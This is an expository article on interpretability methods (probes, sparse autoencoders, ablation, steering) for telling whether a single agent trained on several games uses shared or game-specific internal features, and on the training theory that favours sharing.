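# Shared and environment-specific features in a single agent trained on several environments

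## The question and the tools used to study it

A multi-environment agent is a single neural network that has learned to act in several environments with one set of weights. An environment is a game, simulator or task world with its own observations, rules and rewards. Researchers have built such agents for about a decade. *Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo et al., 2015) trained one network to play ten Atari games, and *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna et al., 2022) trained another, called Gato, on 604 tasks that ranged from Atari to stacking blocks with a real robot arm. Such an agent may use the same internal parts for the same job in every environment, or a separate set of parts for each environment, and its scores could be identical either way.

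For example, a single agent might be trained on three games. In a paddle game, it slides a bar along the bottom of the screen to return a ball. In a driving game, it steers a car through traffic. In a maze, it walks a figure along corridors. In all three, there are moments when something moving is about to touch something else and the agent has to change its movement in time. The ball nears the bottom edge, the car closes on a truck, or the figure is one step from a wall. If some pattern of activity inside the network rises at those moments in the driving game, the question is whether the same pattern also rises in the other two games and serves the same function there.

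An agent trained on several games might use one "collision is near" feature in all of them, a separate detector for each game, or a pattern that is active in every game but matters in only one. Which of these is true matters to interpretability (the study of what networks learn and how they compute it) because it determines whether researchers can reuse an explanation or measuring tool from one environment in another. No published study seems to have catalogued the features of a single multi-game agent and tested each of them causally in every game, so the evidence is partial, and much of it comes from related systems such as small purpose-built networks, robot policies and language models.

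### One network, several games

Most multi-environment agents have a stack of layers shared across environments. The network receives the screen as a list of numbers. Each layer turns the list it receives into a new one (its activations), and a final layer turns the last list into a score for each available action. Designs differ in how the network receives the identity of the game and in whether the games share the final layer.

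The simplest way to identify the task for an agent is with a label. According to the survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most multi-task algorithms use a one-hot code, which has a one in the current task's slot and zeros elsewhere. In *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) instead gave their humanoid-control agent a learned vector for each task, appended to the inputs of the modules that encode the state, predict the next state and choose the action. Gato has no such label. Reed and colleagues placed a stretch of recorded play from the same task before a quarter of the training sequences, and prompted the network with a successful demonstration at test time. In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 41 Atari games without a label or a demonstration prompt. The network has to infer the game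 from image patches, returns, actions and rewards.

Withholding the game's label does not force the network to use the same features across games. Rusu and colleagues remark that Atari screens are very diverse and lack a common statistical basis, and a paddle game and a driving game look so different that a frame or two is probably enough to tell them apart. Once the activations encode which game is being played, any feature can depend on that information, so the network may contain a feature that detects an imminent collision only in the driving game.

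The output layer constrains sharing more directly. Because the ten Atari games had different sets of actions, Rusu and colleagues trained a separate output layer for each game and used the game's label to switch between them. *IPR-1* (2025) describes a variant in which a second network, called a hypernetwork, takes the task's vector and generates the weights of the final layers. Lee and colleagues used one output layer for all their games because the games had a common action space. Liu and colleagues also didn't use separate output layers.

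Separate output layers allow a shared feature to affect actions differently in each environment. Write *h* for the activations of the last common layer and *W*ₑ for the output weights of environment *e*, so that the action scores are *W*ₑ*h*. Let a feature be a direction *d* in the space of *h*. Raising the feature by an amount α changes the scores by α*W*ₑ*d*. If every environment uses the same *W*, this change is the same list of numbers in all of them. If each environment has its own *W*ₑ, learned only from that environment's data, the changes need not be related, so the direction that raises "brake" in the driving game may have no effect in the maze. The environments can therefore share features only up to the last common layer, and each learns its own mapping from "collision is near" to a particular button. A researcher who wants to know whether the feature has the same effect in both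 environments must also match the actions by meaning (braking with standing still, for example), because the third output of one layer has no relation to the third output of the other.

A common output layer removes that barrier, but not completely. The "up" button accelerates the car but walks the figure north, so the same change to the scores produces different behaviour. Gato has one output vocabulary for everything, but it codes button presses as whole numbers below 1,024 and joint torques as numbers from 32,000 upwards. An Atari game and a robot arm therefore use different entries of one output layer, which is close to having two separate layers for the last step of the computation.

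None of these designs shows whether the agent's features are shared or environment-specific. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about behaviour in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, warning that a common pretrained backbone does not by itself demonstrate transfer from one game to another. The common layers of the invented agent might hold a single collision detector used in all three games, or three groups of units that are each active in only one game. The architecture diagram would be the same in both cases.

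### Features, and how to find and test them

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on image classifiers. *Zoom In* defines a feature as a scalar function of the input and claims that a network's features correspond to directions, which are weighted combinations of the units in a layer. For a direction *d* of length one, the feature's strength on a given frame is the dot product *d*·*h*. The strength of "collision is near" should be high when the car closes on the truck and low on an empty road.

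Single units would be easier to study, and sometimes they are enough, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe one unit that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They attribute this to superposition, in which a network spreads a feature over many units to represent more features than it has units. A layer with *n* units has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions but for exponentially many that are almost perpendicular, and using these causes little interference as long as the features involved rarely occur together. The invented agent never receives a paddle frame and a maze frame at the same time, so its network could put a paddle-game feature and an unrelated maze feature on the same direction. The two need not interfere as long as later layers register which game is on.

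A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations. For example, they might label each driving frame by whether a crash follows within ten frames, train a linear probe on most of the frames, check it on the rest, and then apply it unchanged to the maze. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a small linear classifier on frozen activations from 1,600 episodes to predict which opponent a game-playing agent was facing, and tested it on 400 more. The control was an encoder with random weights, which is useful because a classifier can extract a good deal of information even from an untrained network.

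A successful probe shows that information is present, but not whether the agent's actions depend on it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that probing studies found a great deal of such information between 2016 and 2019, and add that researchers still need to be careful about what they conclude from its presence alone.

A probe also finds only what someone thought to label. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a separate network that produces candidate features without labels. It learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns *h* into a much longer list of feature strengths, *z* = ReLU(*Ah* + *b*), where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activations as *ĥ* = *Dz* + *c*, where each column of *D* is the direction of one feature. In the basic version, training minimises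 ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ∑*z*ᵢ. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second, the sparsity penalty, keeps most of the strengths at zero on any one frame. A researcher could train an SAE on frames from all the games and look for a single entry of *z* that rises before collisions in each of them. Barez and colleagues note that by mid-2024 the method worked on models with billions of parameters.

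The name a researcher gives such an entry is a hypothesis. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) disputes two claims that are often made together, that SAE features are interpretable and that they can steer a model. The two claims should be considered separately here, because an entry's value could rise before every collision in every game without affecting the agent's choice of action.

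The remaining tools therefore intervene on the network while it plays. Ablation means removing a feature and measuring how behaviour changes. For a feature direction *d* of length one, the usual operation replaces *h* with *h* − (*d*·*h*)*d*, which deletes the component along *d* and leaves the rest unchanged. If the car then crashes more often but maze play does not change, this is evidence that the network uses the feature only in the driving game.

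Steering instead adds the direction, replacing *h* with *h* + α*d*. Adding enough of the "collision is near" direction should make the agent brake on an empty road. A telling test of whether the environments share a direction is to find it in the driving game, add it during the maze, and see whether the figure stops in an open corridor.

Activation patching replaces the activations a network computes in one run with activations recorded in another. A researcher could record the network as the car closes on the truck and insert that recording while the figure walks down a clear corridor. If the figure stops or turns, later layers are responding to the driving activations much as they would to a nearby wall. A failure is harder to interpret, because the recording also carries the information that this is the driving game, the position of the car and everything else on the screen, any of which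 may disrupt the maze play. Swapping only the component along *d* reduces this problem but requires already knowing *d*.

### Two meanings of "universal"

The well-known universality hypothesis in interpretability does not answer the question about the three games, because Olah and colleagues support it by comparing different networks, not by studying one network that learned several tasks. They state the hypothesis as "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks," where a circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. They found detectors for curves and for boundaries between coarse and fine texture in several image networks with different architectures, and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of the usual ImageNet objects. They call this evidence anecdotal.

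Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, measured how many neurons recur across separately trained models. They ran 100 million tokens of text through five copies of GPT-2, a small language model, that differed only in the random seed. For each neuron in one copy, they found the best-correlated neuron in each of the others, averaged those correlations, and subtracted the figure that a random rotation of the neurons would give. In the medium-sized version of GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3 percent) exceeded their threshold of 0.5, compared with about 4 percent in the small version. A later study of five GPT-2 models, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), found that ablating such neurons raised the model's prediction error significantly, so they do have a function. Still, the great majority of neurons had no counterpart, even though using the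 same architecture and data made the conditions close to the most favourable available.

Individual neurons may be too strict a unit of comparison. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that networks with different seeds learn the same features, but that the feature directions line up only after a rotation of the activation space. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compared two models of program code on two programming languages. It found that the same concepts get dedicated circuitry in both models, but that the models differ in where and how they process them.

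Suppose the hypothesis holds well enough that three separate networks, one trained on each game, all develop a collision detector. This would show that nearness to a collision is worth tracking in each game. It would not show whether one network trained on all three games would have a single detector or three side by side, as if the separate networks had been glued together. Conversely, one agent might use a single detector in every game while an agent trained with a different seed does not. Gurnee and colleagues observe that any claim of universality must state what varies, such as the seed, model size or data. In a multi-environment agent, the environment varies while the weights stay fixed, and evidence from other kinds of variation does not transfer to this case.

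The methods differ too. A single agent runs all its games through the same units, so a direction found in the driving game can be tested in the maze without first finding a rotation to align two networks. Matching the inputs is harder. Gurnee and colleagues could give every network the same text and correlate the responses token by token, but a frame of the paddle game has no counterpart in the driving game. A researcher has to decide which moments in the two games count as the same situation before comparing features, and a poor match can make a shared feature look specific to one game or a game-specific feature look shared.

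## Findings that would show shared, private or superficially shared features

After a researcher has decided which moments in the three games count as the same situation, a candidate feature may still prove to be shared, private or superficially shared. Some of these outcomes can be told apart only by intervening on the network.

### Five outcomes for a candidate feature

A shared functional feature tracks the same property in two or more environments and has the same effect on behaviour in each. In the invented agent, it would be one direction whose activation rises before contact in all three games and makes the agent correct its movement in time. The corrections differ, because the bar has to meet the ball and the car has to miss the truck. The common property is therefore "contact is near". A feature for "danger" could be shared by at most the driving game and the maze.

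A private feature is active and used in only one environment. An example is a direction whose activation rises when the truck is close, stays flat in the other two games, and affects only the driving.

A superficially shared feature is active in several environments but does not have the same function in each. For example, all three games might show something moving fast relative to the agent just before contact. Activation along a direction that tracks fast movement would then rise before contact in every game, even if it affected the agent's button presses only in the driving game and not in the paddle game or the maze.

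Parallel copies are separate private features that do the same job, one in each environment. The agent might have a paddle detector, a truck detector and a wall detector, each with its own direction and each contributing to a timely correction. This could happen even when sharing would be easy. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, say that a modular network should use different weights for very different functions, and the same weights for identical functions that it performs more than once. The typical networks they trained tended to do only the first. When a network had to add two separate pairs of numbers, it learned addition twice.

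A reused direction does unrelated jobs in different environments. For example, superposition permits a direction to mean "truck ahead" in the driving game and "the exit is in view" in the maze. This also fits the definition of superficial sharing, since there is no common job. It is named separately because the network depends on the direction in both games, so removing it worsens performance in both.

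Real features will often fall between these outcomes. *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests* (Soto and Narasiwodeyar, 2023) describes a continuum for brain activity, from representations that do not change with context to ones that change completely. A collision direction that has a large effect on the agent's behavior in the driving game and a small effect in the maze would fall somewhere in the middle.

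### The tests in order of strength

Firing in several environments is the weakest evidence that a feature is shared. Any direction has some value on every frame, and people can usually find something in common among the frames with the highest values. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) had two annotators look for a pattern in the ten sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the language model BERT. Both annotators found one in 80 percent of these sets, compared with 82 percent of the sets for randomly chosen directions and 14 percent of the sets of randomly drawn sentences. An arbitrary direction can therefore produce a coherent set of top frames in each game.

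Finding that the feature tracks the same property in each environment is better evidence that it is shared. To test this, a researcher can label every frame with, say, the time left before contact, and plot the feature's strength against that number separately for each game. The same BERT study shows why each environment should be checked separately. In a dataset of questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages they described dated historical events, and in novels they suggested a third pattern. A researcher who had seen only the Quora questions would have been fairly confident that the neuron responded to questions about songs, but that description would not have fit the other datasets. On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

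Even a feature that tracks its input well may have little effect on the output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave each SAE feature in two sizes of the language model Gemma 2 an input score and an output score. The input score measures how well the feature's associated words match the words that activate it, and the output score measures how much amplifying the feature promotes those associated words. Features rarely scored high on both. Those in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third showed the reverse. One feature fired strongly on "primary", but amplifying it did nothing useful, and at high strength the model repeated "school". In a game agent, an early feature may similarly represent the screen accurately in all three games but have little effect on which button the agent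 presses next.

A probe that works in an environment where it was never trained is stronger evidence of a shared feature than separate probes that each work in their own environment. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* defines cross-condition generalisation performance as a linear decoder's accuracy on conditions left out of its training. Running the collision probe from the driving game on maze frames is a test of this kind.

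Separate probes for each environment can't show whether a feature is shared. Kaplan, Man and Greening (2015), in *Multivariate cross-classification*, describe a brain-imaging experiment in which people made or watched the gestures of rock, paper, scissors. In one region, classifiers could identify the gesture within each condition, but a classifier trained on one condition failed on the other. The region may contain two intermingled populations of neurons, one for each condition. A network with a separate copy of a feature for each environment would give the same result. Kaplan and colleagues also recommend reporting transfer in both directions, because it can succeed in only one. In one experiment, classifiers trained on imagined actions worked on performed actions, but not the reverse.

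A probe on a whole layer may rely on directions other than the candidate feature, so the researcher should also set a threshold on the candidate's own strength in one game and test it in another. A researcher who records a transfer score well below chance as "no transfer" can miss a shared axis. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization*, a classifier trained to tell left from right for a person's own position on a screen scored 0.73 on the position of the prey the person chose and 0.32 on the position of the prey the person did not choose, where chance was 0.5. The 0.32 score means that the axis carried over with its sign reversed.

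Transfer tests can also give false positives, meaning transfer without a shared code. Soto and Narasiwodeyar found strong transfer for position in the primary visual cortex, even though earlier research had established that the code for position and orientation there depends on context. Each point in a brain scan pools many neurons, so two different sets of neurons can produce the same scan. A researcher who reads every unit of an artificial network avoids this problem, unless they average activations over units or screen positions before training the probe. They can still get transfer from an incidental feature, such as brightness, that correlates with the property in both games.

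Probe transfer also does not show whether the agent uses the information. In an extreme case reported in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe recovered the right answer from a model's last layer on trials where the model had answered wrongly, with an accuracy of 0.739, or 37 times chance. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed linguistic properties from a model's activations, measured how its word predictions changed, and concluded that high probe accuracy does not guarantee that the model later uses the property. *Before the Choice* (2026) adds that a deterministic model's activations contain only information already present in its complete input, so a probe needs a baseline that predicts the same property from the input alone.

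Ablation directly tests whether the agent uses a feature. The researcher removes the feature in each game and checks whether the same ability suffers, which the total score is too coarse to show. If the car crashes more often and the maze figure walks into more walls, that supports a shared function, but it does not if the figure instead forgets where it has been. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) states criteria in advance for a similar problem. Removing the candidate features must affect sentences that break a grammatical rule, leave other sentences nearly unchanged, and affect the rule-breaking sentences more than the others. The effect must also be larger than that of removing the same number of randomly chosen features. In the games, frames in which contact is near would take the place of the rule-breaking sentences, and frames with open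 road, open corridor or a ball still far away would take the place of the others.

Random features can be a weak control if they rarely fire. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) matched its random sets to the candidates for how often and how strongly they fired. Removing the candidates lowered accuracy by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points, depending on the SAE and the task, and always by more than the average for the matched sets. Multi-game ablation should also replace a feature's value with its average in that game rather than with zero, which still removes the moment-to-moment signal. If a feature has a high average value throughout the maze, setting it to zero pushes the network into states that never occurred in training, and the agent may perform worse for that reason alone.

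Removing a private feature should harm performance in only one environment. *LangFIR* (2026) shows this pattern for languages. Its method picked two features per layer for each language in the model Llama 3.1 8B, and removing them raised the prediction error for that language with negligible effects on the others. English was an exception, since removing its features had almost no effect in most layers, possibly because the relevant information is spread over many features.

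Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, dispute that such a pattern shows specialisation. They simulated the 3,510-transistor chip of an Atari console, removed transistors one at a time, and checked whether each of three games would still start. Of these removals, 1,565 had no effect and 1,560 stopped every game. Some of the others stopped only one game, which would suggest a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors implement simple functions such as adders and none is specific to a game. One game needed a part that the other two did not. For the invented agent, harm in the driving game alone shows that only the driving game, of the three tested, depends on the feature. A fourth game with traffic might also depend on it. Jonas and Kording suggest isolating single functions, which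 is feasible with game agents because a researcher can build a test level with one truck, one lane and nothing else to do.

A removal that does no harm is even harder to interpret, because networks can hold redundant features. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studied how a language model picks the right name to complete a sentence about one person giving something to another. Removing a single name feature weakened the model's preference for that name, but removing fifteen such features together only lowered accuracy from 100 to 98.4 percent. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) describes how redundancy misleads causal tests. If the activations hold two copies of some information and the model uses only one, a researcher who alters the other will see no change and wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the information. Similarly, if an agent has a shared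 collision detector and a backup used only in the maze, removing the detector might not harm maze performance, so the detector could look specific to driving. Removing both together would settle the question.

Steering is the most demanding test. The researcher adds the feature's direction to the agent's activations when nothing is near and looks for the matching behaviour in each game. Because the games have different controls, the researcher has to predict a movement rather than a particular button press, and has to do so before running the test. In the paddle game, for example, the bar should start moving towards the ball's column early. The amount added should match the feature's normal range in that game. The researcher should also add random directions of the same length for comparison, because a big enough push in almost any direction might make the figure stop.

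*Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) defines a set of features as sufficient if activating it improves reasoning in the target language, necessary if suppressing it degrades reasoning in the reference language, and specific if matched random features do not have the same effect. The paper therefore tests sufficiency in one language and necessity in the other. In a game agent, a shared functional feature should be both sufficient and necessary in every game where the researcher claims it is shared.

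Recurring features can fail these last two tests. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) found 22 SAE features in Gemma 3 that appeared in all four of its translation settings. If these were common translation features, amplifying one should improve translations and removing it should worsen them by a similar amount. Only one of the 22 behaved this way, and only one feature did in Gemma 2. The failed candidates lacked the expected effects even in the setting where the search had found them.

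Steering can also fail for a feature that the network uses. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) found that steering some robot-policy features with clear meanings had weak or unpredictable effects, and they suggest that later nonlinear steps may be responsible. A negative steering result is therefore weaker evidence than a positive one.

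### A score for how widely an effect spreads

With three games a researcher can read the results by eye, but with forty a single number helps. Let *e*ᵢ be the size of some effect of the feature in environment *i*, such as how often it fires there or how much return (total reward) the agent loses without it. The spread score is

PR = (∑|*e*ᵢ|)² / ∑*e*ᵢ²

This is the participation ratio, a standard measure of how many terms contribute to a total. It equals 1 if the effect occurs in only one environment, and the number of environments if the effect is the same size in all of them.

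In an invented example, a feature fires on 10 percent of paddle frames, 9 percent of driving frames and 11 percent of maze frames. These rates sum to 0.30, whose square is 0.09, and their squares sum to 0.0302, so PR is 0.09/0.0302, or 2.98. By this measure, the feature is shared almost perfectly.

The researcher then removes the feature and expresses the loss in each game as a fraction of the agent's normal return, so that the games can be compared. The losses in the three games are 0.25, 0.01 and 0.00. The square of their sum is 0.26² = 0.0676 and the sum of their squares is 0.0626, so PR is 0.0676/0.0626 = 1.08. The feature looks shared, but the agent uses it in one environment.

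The score ignores the overall size of the losses, so losses of 0.001 in each game would give the maximum score of 3 even if they were noise. A researcher should compute it only when at least one loss clearly exceeds the matched random control. The score also ignores sign, so it would treat a feature whose removal helps in the maze and hurts in the driving game as if removal had the same effect in both.

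A high score on both firing and ablation still does not prove a common function. Suppose the losses had been 0.20, 0.18 and 0.22. They are twice the firing rates, so PR is again 2.98. A reused direction that means "the ball is moving left" in the paddle game, "truck ahead" in the driving game and "the exit is in view" in the maze could produce these figures. In the real example of the game chip, if a game that fails to start counts as a loss of 1, each of the 1,560 transistors that stopped all three games has a PR of 3. These transistors did not all do the same thing, and the score does not show what each one did. To distinguish a common function from a reused direction, the researcher has to examine the frames on which the feature fires and the particular mistakes that follow its removal.

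*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) scored neurons for their importance to 46 language tasks, using a linear approximation of their causal role. It labelled a neuron "Shared" if the scores tied it to two or more domains of tasks. It then tested all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks to see whether removing the neurons for one task harmed the other. This pairwise design would suit a multi-game agent, but the "Shared" label alone would not distinguish a direction reused for different purposes from a function the games have in common.

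### Everyday causes of superficial sharing

Games share many properties unrelated to the job under study, and most of these are easy to check once someone thinks of them.

Brightness is the simplest case. Contact often comes with a flash or a large object filling the view, so a direction that tracks average brightness will rise at those moments too. The researcher can darken or brighten a frame while leaving every object in place, and check whether the feature tracks brightness or distance. For probes, *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) provides a statistical version of this control. It measures how much a representation adds to a baseline's prediction of a property. In the paper, the property was a word's part of speech and the baseline was the word's identity. In a game, the baseline could include average brightness, the amount of change between frames and the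 digits of the score.

Distinguishing a contact feature from a motion feature requires scenes in which speed does not predict contact. A contact feature should respond more to a truck drifting slowly into the car's path than to one speeding harmlessly past in the next lane.

A feature that seems to respond to a hit, a pass or a pickup may instead track the score display, which changes just after each of these events. This is especially likely if the digits occupy the same corner of the screen in several games. Freezing or covering the digits exposes this, provided the agent still plays normally.

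A feature may be active in all games because it responds to the start of an episode, which every game has. Swann and colleagues describe a feature that fired in about 73 percent of episodes, across scenes and tasks, but only within the first 20 time steps. They attribute it to the robot arm's home position. Such a feature is general in a sense, but it is not evidence of shared skills. To test whether a feature depends on elapsed time, a researcher can compare frames at equal times since the reset or start play from a saved state in the middle of a game.

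Button outputs are a more likely cause of superficial sharing in the later layers, where Arad and colleagues found features that align with what the model is about to produce. Activation along a direction may rise before contact in two games only because the agent is about to press "left" in both. Researchers can control for this by comparing only frames on which the agent presses "left". A contact feature should still separate the frames where something is close from those where the agent is just changing lanes.

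The last common cause of superficial sharing is environment identity. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a linear classifier could separate their four text datasets with high accuracy from BERT's activations. A direction that is high throughout the paddle and driving games will look active in both, even if it doesn't track contact in either. Subtracting each game's average activation before comparing them removes this constant part. A shared contact feature should still rise and fall with contact within each game.

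These controls can overcorrect. If the agent detects contact partly through motion, subtracting everything motion predicts will remove part of the real feature. Scenes that vary one thing at a time are safer than a statistical correction, although they take more work to build.

### When every feature looks private

A researcher who runs all of these tests and finds no shared functional features needs to have searched adequately before concluding that the whole network has only private ones. The search should cover several layers and include directions and groups of features as well as single units. It should also be able to find a shared feature that is known to exist, for instance in a small network built to contain one. SAEs also introduce errors, including features that fail to fire on relevant inputs. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, found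 that 82 of 1,347 easily interpreted features fired on at most half of new texts written to resemble the ones that activated them. If an SAE misses a shared feature in the maze, that feature will look private to the driving game.

Selecting candidate features in only one environment can also hide shared ones. Kaplan and colleagues point out that the parts of a brain scan that best distinguish two objects by sight may differ from the parts that distinguish them by both sight and touch. Likewise, a researcher who picks the hundred best contact features in the driving game and then tests only those in the maze may have already discarded the shared ones.

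The environments must also have structure in common. A driving game and a card game may not require any of the same computations, in which case a lack of shared features would not show how the network organises its knowledge. The addition experiment by Csordás and colleagues is a useful model because both sums were the same operation on numbers drawn from the same distribution, so the network could have reused the same weights for both. For games, the nearest equivalent is two games with the same rules but different graphics.

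Finally, the researcher has to check for parallel copies, because a network with a separate contact detector for each of three games and a network whose games call for different skills would both contain only private features. Features are candidate copies if they track the same property and removing them leads to similar mistakes. Csordás and colleagues confirmed their copies by deletion. When they removed all the weights that an LSTM, a type of neural network, needed for the first of two sums, accuracy on that sum fell to 2 percent and accuracy on the other stayed at 100 percent. They worked with individual weights because two functions can pass through the same units while separate weights do the computation. A feature common to several games may likewise only carry signals, and the circuits that compute it may still be private.

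### From results to outcomes

No single test separates the five outcomes. Soto and Narasiwodeyar reached a similar conclusion for brain imaging, where researchers usually test only against specificity, the hypothesis that a code is specific to its context. They recommend also testing against invariance, the hypothesis that the code does not change with context, and they provide a table for interpreting the combined results. A tolerant code is likely if researchers reject only specificity, and a context-dependent code is likely if they reject only invariance. Rejecting both or neither is inconclusive. The table below extends this approach to ablation and steering, and assumes that the controls for brightness, motion and the rest are in place.

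| Firing and property tracked | Probe trained in one environment, tested in another | Ablation | Steering | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires in several, same property | Works in both directions | Harms the same ability in each | Matching behaviour in each | Shared functional feature |
| Fires in one | Fails | Harms one environment | Works in that environment | Private feature, at least among the environments tested |
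| Fires in several, same or incidental property | May work | Harms one environment or none, even with backups removed | Works in one or none | Superficially shared feature |
| Two or more features, each firing in one environment, all tracking the same property | Fails | Each harms the same ability, in its own environment | Each gives the matching behaviour in its own environment | Parallel copies |
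| Fires in several, different properties | Usually near chance | Harms a different ability in each | Unrelated behaviour in each | Reused direction |
| Fires in several, same property | Works | Little harm alone, harm to the same ability in each once backups are removed | Matching behaviour in each | Shared functional feature with backups |
| Fires in several, rises with the property in one and falls with it in another | Well below chance | Harms the same ability in each | Opposite behaviour | Common axis with reversed sign, so only partly shared |
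| Fires in several, same property | Works | No harm, backups not tested | No clear effect | Undecided |

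## Theory of when training favours shared features

An agent with one contact detector can earn the same scores as an agent with three parallel copies, so reward alone does not favour either. Any preference has to come from how training reaches those scores. Training may build a feature shared across games sooner than one specific to one game, updates from different games may conflict, and a narrow network may run short of capacity. No theory covers all of these effects in a deep network that learns several games, but simpler models cover them separately.

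### A model with shared and private parts

Borsa, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2016), in *Learning Shared Representations for Value Functions in Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, use a model with room for both kinds of feature. It describes the value Qₜ(s, a), which is the total reward an agent can expect in task *t* if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then acts on its policy, with later rewards counting for less. The model is

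Qₜ(s, a) = (wₜᵀ + vₜᵀU) Φ(s, a)

Φ(s, a) is a long list of basic features of the state and action, the same for every task. U is a matrix that all the tasks share. Each of its few rows combines the basic features into one shared feature, so UΦ is a short list of shared features. The vector vₜ holds task *t*'s weights on that short list. The vector wₜ holds the task's weights directly on the basic features and is sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero. In the invented agent, one row of U might compute "contact is near", while wₜ for the driving game might pick out the lane markings.

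If U = 0, there is no common part, so each task is learned from its own data alone and every feature is private. The private part disappears if wₜ = 0 for every task, and the values for all tasks must then come from the same small set of shared features.

The formula does not determine which features are shared. Replacing wₜ with wₜ + Uᵀvₜ and setting U to zero gives the same values with no shared features. Borsa and colleagues discourage this by penalising wₜ during training unless it is sparse. Ordinary training of a deep network usually has no penalty aimed at private features, so a preference for sharing would have to come from something else.

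Borsa and colleagues tested the model on a small grid of four rooms, with 30 tasks that each rewarded the agent for reaching a different square. With only 500 samples of random exploration per task, learning the tasks jointly produced much better policies than learning them one by one. Adding the private part improved most tasks further. Only three of the model's five common features carried much weight. On ten new target squares, an agent that started with the common features needed about half as much data as one that did not.

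This case is very favourable for sharing because the rooms, walls and moves were the same in all 30 tasks, but the common features did not fully meet the definition of a shared functional feature. The weights on two of them changed sign from task to task, and the signs indicated which room held the target. A feature that raised the value of northern squares in one task could raise the value of southern squares in another. The table above lists this pattern as a common axis with reversed sign.

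### Why a common feature learns faster

Suppose the three games supply equal amounts of data and detecting that contact is near requires the same computation in each. A shared detector then receives weight updates from all three games, while a separate detector for one game receives them only from that game. The shared detector therefore improves faster, and as it does, it removes the errors that the separate detectors would have learned from.

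Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, worked this out exactly for gated deep linear networks. These networks multiply their input by a series of weight matrices, and gates determine which matrices are in use for each example. The main case they analyse has M separate inputs, M separate outputs and a middle section that connects them. Each task pairs one input with one output, so there are M² possible tasks, all with the same correct mapping. For the invented agent, the inputs would be the three screens and the outputs the three sets of controls.

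Let P be the number of input-output routes that pass through the same middle weights. Learning then follows two equations:

τ dB₁/dt = (√P/M²) B₂B₁ [S − B₂B₁²D]

τ dB₂/dt = (P/M²) B₁² [S − B₂B₁²D]

B₁ is the strength of the input and output weights, and B₂ is the strength of the middle weights. S measures how strongly the inputs predict the correct outputs, D measures how much the inputs vary, and τ sets the time scale. The term in square brackets is the remaining error, which falls to zero as the weights approach the right strength.

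With three inputs and three outputs, P is 9 if every route uses the same middle weights and 1 if every route has its own. When the weights are equally strong, the shared middle weights learn nine times as fast as the private ones, and the input and output weights attached to them learn three times as fast. If a network has both kinds of route, the shared one reduces the error first and leaves little for the private ones to learn. Saxe and colleagues describe this as a race between pathways.

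The advantage of sharing depends on how many combinations of input and output the network sees in training. In simulations with ten inputs and ten outputs, the shared solution reliably dominated once training covered about 40 percent of the combinations. The network then performed well even on combinations it had never seen. Saxe and colleagues found roughly the same threshold on modified versions of two standard image datasets, one with 10,000 tasks and the other with 1,600.

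Most game agents are trained on far fewer combinations. If each game has its own output layer, training pairs each screen with only one set of controls. That is three of nine combinations for the invented agent and ten of 100 for the network that Rusu and colleagues trained on ten Atari games. The 40 percent threshold may not apply to such small numbers of games or to ordinary deep networks. The middle layers would still receive updates from every game, so the theory predicts a weaker preference for sharing in these agents.

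Training also favoured shared routes only when the initial weights were small. With large initial weights, the random connections already produce features sufficient to solve the tasks, so training hardly changes them. The networks that Saxe and colleagues initialised this way kept a distinct representation for each input and failed on new combinations. Their training error still fell to zero, so performance on the trained tasks did not distinguish them from networks that had learned shared routes.

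The theory assumes two things that a game agent would have to discover. The gates are set in advance so that every input can reach the common weights, and the mapping is the same on every route. Csordás and colleagues' networks learned addition twice, once for each pair of numbers. The mapping was the same both times, but nobody had set up a route from both pairs to the same weights, which may be why the networks did not share weights between them. A game agent has the same difficulty because it must convert a truck and a maze wall into a common form before one detector can serve both.

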